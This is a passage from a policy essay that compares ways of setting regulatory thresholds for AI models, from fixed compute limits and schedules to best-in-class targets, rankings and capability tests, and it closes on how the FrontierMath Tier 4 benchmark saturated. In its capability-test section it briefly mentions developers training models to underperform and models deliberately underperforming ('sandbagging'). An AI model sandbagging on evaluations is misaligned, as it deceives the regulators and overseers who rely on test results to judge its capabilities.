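| Design | Who can game it | How often it needs revision | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Developers that stop just below it or distil from a larger model | About once a year | Training compute |
| Scheduled tightening | The same developers, and lobbyists while the legislature sets the schedule | When progress departs from the schedule | Training compute and the rate of progress |
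| Best in class | A leader with a showcase product; companies that obtain a category of their own | The rule rarely, the measurements every few months | Energy or compute per task for each product |
| Position among current models | Developers that hide a large run or publish many small models | The rule rarely, the list constantly | Training compute of every relevant model |
| Capability test | Developers that train for the test or make a model underperform | Whenever the best models reach the top score | Performance, by testers with full access |

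#### Fixed values and schedules

A fixed threshold is easy to avoid. A developer who stops 1% below it gives up the equivalent of about three days of progress at a rate of 3× a year. Distillation is a more serious way around it. An earlier version of New York's law covered distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, but the definition in the amended text leaves them out.

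A regulator can allow for progress by setting the compute threshold low enough to last until the next revision. If methods improve 3× a year and revisions come yearly, the threshold should start at a third of the compute that matters today. At 10× a year with two years between revisions, it should start at a hundredth. That would lower a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²³, which would cover every model the EU considers general-purpose. Slower revision therefore means burdening more harmless developers.

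Revising a threshold is slow in practice. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by three more. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but put off work on energy reporting. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission had not committed to an update as of April, and the July text still contains the original number. Under *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), California's Department of Technology advises the legislature on the law's scope. New York's new office will recommend changes every year from 2028. In both states, lawmakers would then have to act on the advice.

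A schedule avoids the wait by fixing future values in advance, as Germany does with its PUE limits. For training compute, lawmakers have to guess the rate of progress when they set the schedule. Suppose a law starts with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and divides it by three each year, so that it reaches 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP after three years. If methods improved 6× a year, a model as capable as one trained at the original threshold would need only an eighth of that compute, and the law would miss it. If methods improved 2.1× a year, the same capability would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the law would also cover many weaker models.

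A threshold set in money also moves without being amended, but upwards, because the same sum buys more compute as prices fall. SB 1047, a Californian bill vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. From 2027 a state agency would have set the number of operations, while the cost condition stayed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. At the 2024 prices Heim and Koessler assume, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After three years of 1.3× annual improvement in price-performance, it buys about 3.1 × 10²⁶. The cost condition keeps small companies out of the rule's scope, but it also exempts even the most capable models that cost less than the threshold.

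#### Best in class

Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, bases each target on the most efficient product on the market in a category, such as refrigerators of a certain size, and adjusts it for expected technical progress. Manufacturers have several years to meet the target. It applies to the average product each one sells, so a manufacturer can still sell inefficient models if it sells enough efficient ones. The government can publicly name companies that miss the target and, if they ignore its recommendations, order them to comply.

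When a technology improves slowly, this approach requires followers to catch up with the leader, and the government doesn't need to know what is possible. Computers improved too fast for it. According to Japan's economy ministry, the target set for 1997 to 2005 required an 83% cut in the power computers used for a given processing speed. Manufacturers achieved 99.1%, so their computers used about a nineteenth of the power the target allowed. Air conditioners improved by 67.8%, when officials had expected 66.1%. Air conditioners might also have improved without the programme, but the target can hardly have been the reason computers improved.

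AI models would need much shorter deadlines. If the best service uses a third of the energy per task that a rival does, and methods improve 3× a year, the rival will reach that level within a year even without a target. A three-month deadline would require faster improvement, provided that officials could test every service that often. The leader could publish a tiny, unprofitable model that scores well on the official tasks and sets a standard nobody else can meet. Rivals would then ask for separate categories for long documents, speech or programming.

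Best-in-class targets are also risky for training methods, because every developer would have to adopt the leader's methods or find equally good ones, which would help more developers reach dangerous capabilities. The risk is smaller for inference on ordinary tasks, where the programme could compare energy per correct answer without affecting the compute used in training.

#### Position among current models

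Heim and Koessler suggest that a threshold could follow the largest training run, for example by always staying at a tenth of its compute. A percentile threshold works similarly, covering perhaps the top 10% of models by training compute. Either rule focuses on the leading developers and limits the number of companies involved. But if compute grows fourfold a year, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would reach the level of today's largest run in about 20 months. After that, a new model trained with as much compute as today's largest would escape the rule, even though better methods would make it more capable. This design suits a government that fears unknown capabilities at the frontier, but not one that fears a known capability becoming cheap to develop.

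Both rules require a list of models. A company can keep the threshold down for everyone by concealing its largest run, or raise it by wasting compute on one enormous run. A percentile also depends on how many small models are listed. If there are 100 models, the top 10% contains ten. If someone uploads another 100 tiny ones, it contains twenty, and ten more developers acquire duties although their models have not changed.

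#### Capability tests

A capability test is the most direct way to measure what concerns a safety regulator, and it remains useful as methods improve. It would flag a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities whether training took 10²⁶ FLOP or 10²². But the test comes after training, when someone may already have stolen the weights. It also takes expert work, and failing to find a capability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. A company could choose favourable tests or train the model to underperform when tested. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

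*Effective compute* is an attempt to combine the two measures. It multiplies training compute by the gain from better methods, relative to a reference model. If a new model used 10²⁵ FLOP and its methods are four times as efficient as GPT-4's, its effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP relative to GPT-4. In principle this corrects for erosion, but a regulator would need an agreed test of performance and the same uncertain estimates of progress that make targets hard to set. Heim and Koessler recommend that companies use effective compute internally to decide when to test a model during training, but they advise regulators against using it.

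### The yardstick expires too

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, and is meant to resemble research. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

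The two scores come from partly different problems. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the first score would have been about 9% of the answerable problems, instead of 5% of all of them. That difference explains very little of the rise to 97.6%.

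Suppose a legislature had decided in July 2025 that a score of 50% on Tier 4 would trigger safety duties. The rule would have covered no model at first, but it would have covered the best ones before a typical law could take effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. In less than half that time, Tier 4 went from almost too hard for any model to too easy to tell the best ones apart.

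Saturation harms some rules more than others. If a test directly measures something dangerous, such as whether a model can guide a novice through a step in making a pathogen, a perfect score is still a reason for caution. The rule has to change only if officials want to know which of several dangerous models is worst. A rule that covers the most advanced models needs a test on which those models' scores still differ. Under an efficiency target, developers can keep cutting the compute needed to reach 97% on Tier 4 long after customers have moved on to harder work, so the official figure could improve every year while the energy used for typical tasks rises.

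Regulators could replace a test before it saturates and link the new one to the old by giving both to the same models. Ho and colleagues' capability scale links 38 tests this way. But each link adds error, and leaked questions can distort it, as Zhu found when measuring the price of AI. Test writers would also need to stay ahead of the models. For Tier 4, Epoch AI asked professional mathematicians for problems that should take experts weeks, and the test lasted a little over a year.
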